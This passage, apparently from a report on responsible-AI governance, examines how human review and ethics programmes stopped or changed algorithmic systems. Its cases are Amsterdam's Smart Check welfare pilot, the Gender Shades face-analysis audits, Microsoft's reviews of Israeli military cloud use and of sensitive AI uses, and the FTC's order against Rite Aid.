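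The lender could remove much of this pressure by treating reversals and confirmations alike. An officer who has to write two sentences to reverse a refusal should also have to write two to confirm one. If the lender investigates reversals that end in default, it should also investigate a sample of confirmed refusals. It should not set a target for the number of overrides, because a minimum encourages officers to reverse good decisions and a maximum encourages them to confirm bad ones.

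Officers still need to be checked even when they are protected, because some overrides are careless or prejudiced, and people who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But a single default is poor evidence of a bad decision, since a borrower with a 95% chance of repaying still has a 1 in 20 chance of defaulting. The lender should judge officers on whether they catch planted errors and on large numbers of decisions, including whether they reverse refusals equally often for similar applicants from different groups.

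An outsider can test this protection by asking what happened to the people who used it. If the lender has 20 officers, an auditor could compare the pay, promotions and dismissals of the five who overrode the model most with those of the five who overrode it least, after allowing for their accuracy. Five people are too few for a statistical conclusion, but the auditor can read their files and interview them. If two accurate officers received warnings for working too slowly, their colleagues will probably know, whatever authority the lender's policy gives them.

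## Programmes that stopped or changed a system

A reviewer with real authority, such as a screener in Allegheny County, corrects a system's mistakes one at a time, but a responsible-AI programme can also stop or change the system.

### The costly-change test

One reasonable test of a programme is whether its review led the organisation to stop, delay or alter a system and accept some loss as a result. Suppose the invented lender's ethics board delays a credit model by three months so that the data scientists can retrain it on better data, and the lender loses $200,000 of expected profit. The lender would probably not have accepted that loss without the board. If the board had only asked the data scientists to remove an input that barely affected the scores, they might have removed it anyway.

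An outsider who applies this test needs to know what the organisation planned before the review, what it did afterwards, and why. The reason is the hardest to establish, because a company that cancels an unprofitable product can credit its ethics board. The test also measures only whether a board had influence, not whether that influence reduced harm. A board could delay a model that was fairer than the one already in use, which would leave applicants worse off.

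The test mainly misses good early advice. If an ethicist talks the data scientists out of a bad idea in the first week, before anything is built, there is no system to stop and dropping the idea costs almost nothing. A lender that cancels three finished models a year would do well on the test, while one whose ethicists prevented eight bad models at the first meeting would appear to have done nothing.

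The lender could make the effects of early advice easier to see by having each team write down its plans before first meeting an ethicist, then comparing those plans with what the team launches. If it had more projects than its ethicists could handle, it could randomly choose which teams got early advice and compare the resulting models. If a lender built only four models a year, it would take a long time to collect enough results for this second comparison.

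### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Caseworkers were making that decision, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, so a needless investigation is unpleasant for the applicant. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people, find more real errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

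Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles and then wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Most of them were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam took almost every precaution that advocates of responsible AI recommend, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by three news organisations that obtained the pilot's model and data. The data scientists chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each welfare applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city assessed the effects on human rights and got approval from its data protection officer, the Amsterdam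 Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte.

The city defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. The first version, trained on 3,400 past investigations, failed that standard in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, although nationality was not an input. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men.

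The data scientists then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had made meaningful errors, they gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

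The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project from the start. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

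When only 3% of applications are fraudulent, a model can catch most of the fraud and still flag mostly honest people. Of 1,600 applications, 48 would be fraudulent. A hypothetical model that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of honest applicants would flag about 38 fraudulent applications and 155 honest ones, so about four in five of the applications it flagged would be honest. Smart Check looked for major errors of any kind, which may be more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags could have been wrong.

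Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting. He argued that error rates could be equal for migrants as a whole but still unequal for migrant women, and that fixing this could leave migrant women in some postcodes worse off.

The city went ahead with the pilot. Members of the elected city council heard about it only in the month it was due to start, and did not get a vote. In the Dutch register of government algorithms, the Municipality of Amsterdam listed the pilot as running from April to July 2023. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person also reviewed each one.

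Smart Check flagged more people for investigation instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The journalists later found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not checked for.

The training data may explain the reversal. The data scientists had corrected the model using data on people the city had already chosen to investigate, who differ as a group from ordinary applicants. The test data would then have been unrepresentative from the beginning, so the reversal would not be drift. The pilot was also small, so chance may have contributed.

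The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did Amsterdam's programme work?

On the favourable reading, the city tried a system cautiously, measured it on real applications and stopped before the system replaced the caseworkers. The city gave up hoped-for savings and wrote off €535,000, so the decision passes the costly-change test. A city without such a programme might have launched the version from May 2022. The spending was also a reasonable gamble. If success was worth €2.4 million a year, a 23% chance of success was enough for one year's expected savings to cover the spending, ignoring running costs.

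Smart Check was also no better than the caseworkers, so a city with no interest in fairness might have dropped it too. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that the ethics work stopped the system. But the project's manager wanted to continue, and Groot Wassink told the city council that the reason for dropping it was bias.

A critical interpretation is that the city spent years learning what the people affected had told it in 2022. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as whether profiling welfare applicants is justified. IJmker also asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply for it.

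The safeguards may even have made the project possible. After the childcare scandal, a Dutch politician would have struggled to defend a new fraud algorithm without bias tests and outside approval. If so, the alternative to Smart Check was no algorithm rather than a worse one, and the programme protected applicants from a risk it had helped to create. Green similarly objects that human reviewers make flawed algorithms acceptable.

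The favourable reading is right about the decision to stop. An official with the necessary power made that decision using evidence from real applications. The critical reading is stronger on the decision to start, because the Participation Council could only advise and the city council could not vote. Measuring a model's error rates in a pilot can show whether the model is biased, but not whether a city should profile people who ask for help.

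Ending the pilot also returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased. Amsterdam promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times.

### Naming companies in public

Outsiders with no formal power over a company can sometimes get it to change a product by publishing test results. In 2017 two researchers tested how accurately commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Their paper, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), reported error rates of at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

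The companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018, by which time all three had released new versions:

| | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
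| Megvii | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

The researchers had not shared their photographs, so the companies could not have tuned their software to those particular faces. Raji and Buolamwini also tested software from two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified 8.7% of all faces and 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 6.6% and 22.5%. These error rates were similar to those of the named companies before the first audit was published.

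Publicity probably helped. The timing fits, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the first audit had highlighted. Naming several competitors together may have added pressure, since none would want to be the last to respond. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so the comparison cannot show how much companies improve without being named. Amazon was also not a typical unnamed company, since the researchers chose it because it was promoting its face recognition to police.

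A company under public pressure tends to fix what the audit measured, but software that guesses gender accurately can still be a bad thing to sell for some purposes. In 2022 Microsoft restricted its face-analysis tools after work with outside researchers raised doubts about their reliability. One problem, according to Fortune (2022), was that the link between facial expressions and emotions did not hold across regions and groups. Microsoft also withdrew the feature that guessed gender, which it had made much more accurate four years earlier.

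### Microsoft's two reviews of an Israeli customer

Microsoft sells cloud storage and AI services to Israel's defence ministry. In 2025 employees and members of the public objected that the Israeli military might be using them to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found "no evidence to date" that this had happened. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds.

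On 6 August an investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli outlets alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The documents suggested that the military kept 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes. Microsoft denied knowing of any surveillance of civilians, and the Israeli military denied working with Microsoft to store data.

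Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft cut off some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

This decision cost Microsoft revenue, although it has kept other business with the ministry. According to the leaked documents, the company had estimated in 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

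The contrast between the reviews reflects poorly on Microsoft's internal controls. Smith said the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaching customers' privacy. But the second review, like the first, did not open the customer's files. It relied on Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, which a company can examine without waiting for a newspaper report. The reporters' precise allegation did make it easier to know which records mattered.

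The surveillance may have continued after Microsoft stopped the services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If the ministry did so, Microsoft ended its own part in the alleged harm but did little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded.

In the summary, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) covered in June, Microsoft left the findings unchanged and promised better checks before national-security contracts and clearer ways to escalate concerns. It also described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. A month earlier, EFF, a digital-rights group, had joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings. The summary is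 a few pages long, so outsiders still depend heavily on Microsoft's account of what its lawyers found.

### Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews

Microsoft also runs a Sensitive Uses programme, which reviews AI systems before release if they could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities, cause significant injury or restrict human rights. Since 2019 it has handled more than 1,900 cases, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). These figures are for submissions and do not show how many the reviewers refused, delayed or changed.

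The case studies in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) do describe changes. One concerns software that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. After the review, the feature was off by default, and a radiologist had to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. Another concerns a talking version of the Copilot assistant, whose developers added a check to block it from imitating a real person's voice. These are sensible precautions, but the case studies don't show what the developers would have done without the review, and Microsoft chose which cases to publish.

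Refused sales are better evidence of a costly change. In 2019 Smith said that Microsoft had refused to supply face recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped. The software's unequal accuracy would have led officers to hold women and minorities for questioning more often, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*. Smith did not name the agency, so outsiders cannot easily check the story or learn whether the agency bought similar software elsewhere.

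### The order against Rite Aid

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can force a company to test and monitor its systems. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to identify suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers after false matches, and that false matches were more likely in stores in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not checked the software's accuracy before using it or monitored false matches afterwards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the technology as a pilot in a limited number of stores.

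The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the models built from them. It also legally required Rite Aid to test any similar biometric system before launch and regularly afterwards, and to switch the system off if it could not control the risks.

Rite Aid had already turned off its cameras' face recognition in 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation, so the order did not stop a system in use. The company closed its last stores in 2025 after a second bankruptcy, so the monitoring rules were never properly tested there.

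### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could stop the system | What outsiders could see | Measurement in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | A senior city official | The model and pilot data, after a records request | Yes, on nearly 1,600 applications |
| Face analysis | Each company | Error rates on the researchers' photographs | No, only repeated tests |
| Microsoft's Israeli customer | Microsoft, for its own services | Leaked documents and Microsoft's summaries | Storage use, but not the content |
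| Sensitive Uses | Microsoft | Totals and chosen case studies | Varies by product |
| Rite Aid | The company, and later the FTC | Press reports and the FTC's complaint | Allegedly none before the order |

In every case except Sensitive Uses, someone outside the project either obtained evidence that its managers did not control or could act against their wishes. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink could overrule a team that wanted another year. The researchers who tested face analysis could not overrule the companies, but they could publish results that the companies cared about. Microsoft could have cut off its customer in May 2025 but did so only after the press supplied better evidence.

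Live measurement made the clearest difference in Amsterdam, where the corrected model had passed earlier tests and three expert reviews. Microsoft could measure how much data its customer stored, but could not tell from that alone whose calls had been recorded.

These cases cannot show how often programmes succeed, because they became well known after something had visibly changed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 organisations with programmes stop a harmful system in a given year, and ten of those stops reach the news. Studying the ten can show how a programme succeeds, but the same ten stories could have appeared if 500 organisations had stopped a system and the press had missed more of them. Good early advice is also missing from the news, so the true rate could be higher or lower than the coverage suggests. Microsoft could provide a rate for one large company by publishing how many of its 450 recent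 cases ended in a refusal, a delay or an expensive change.
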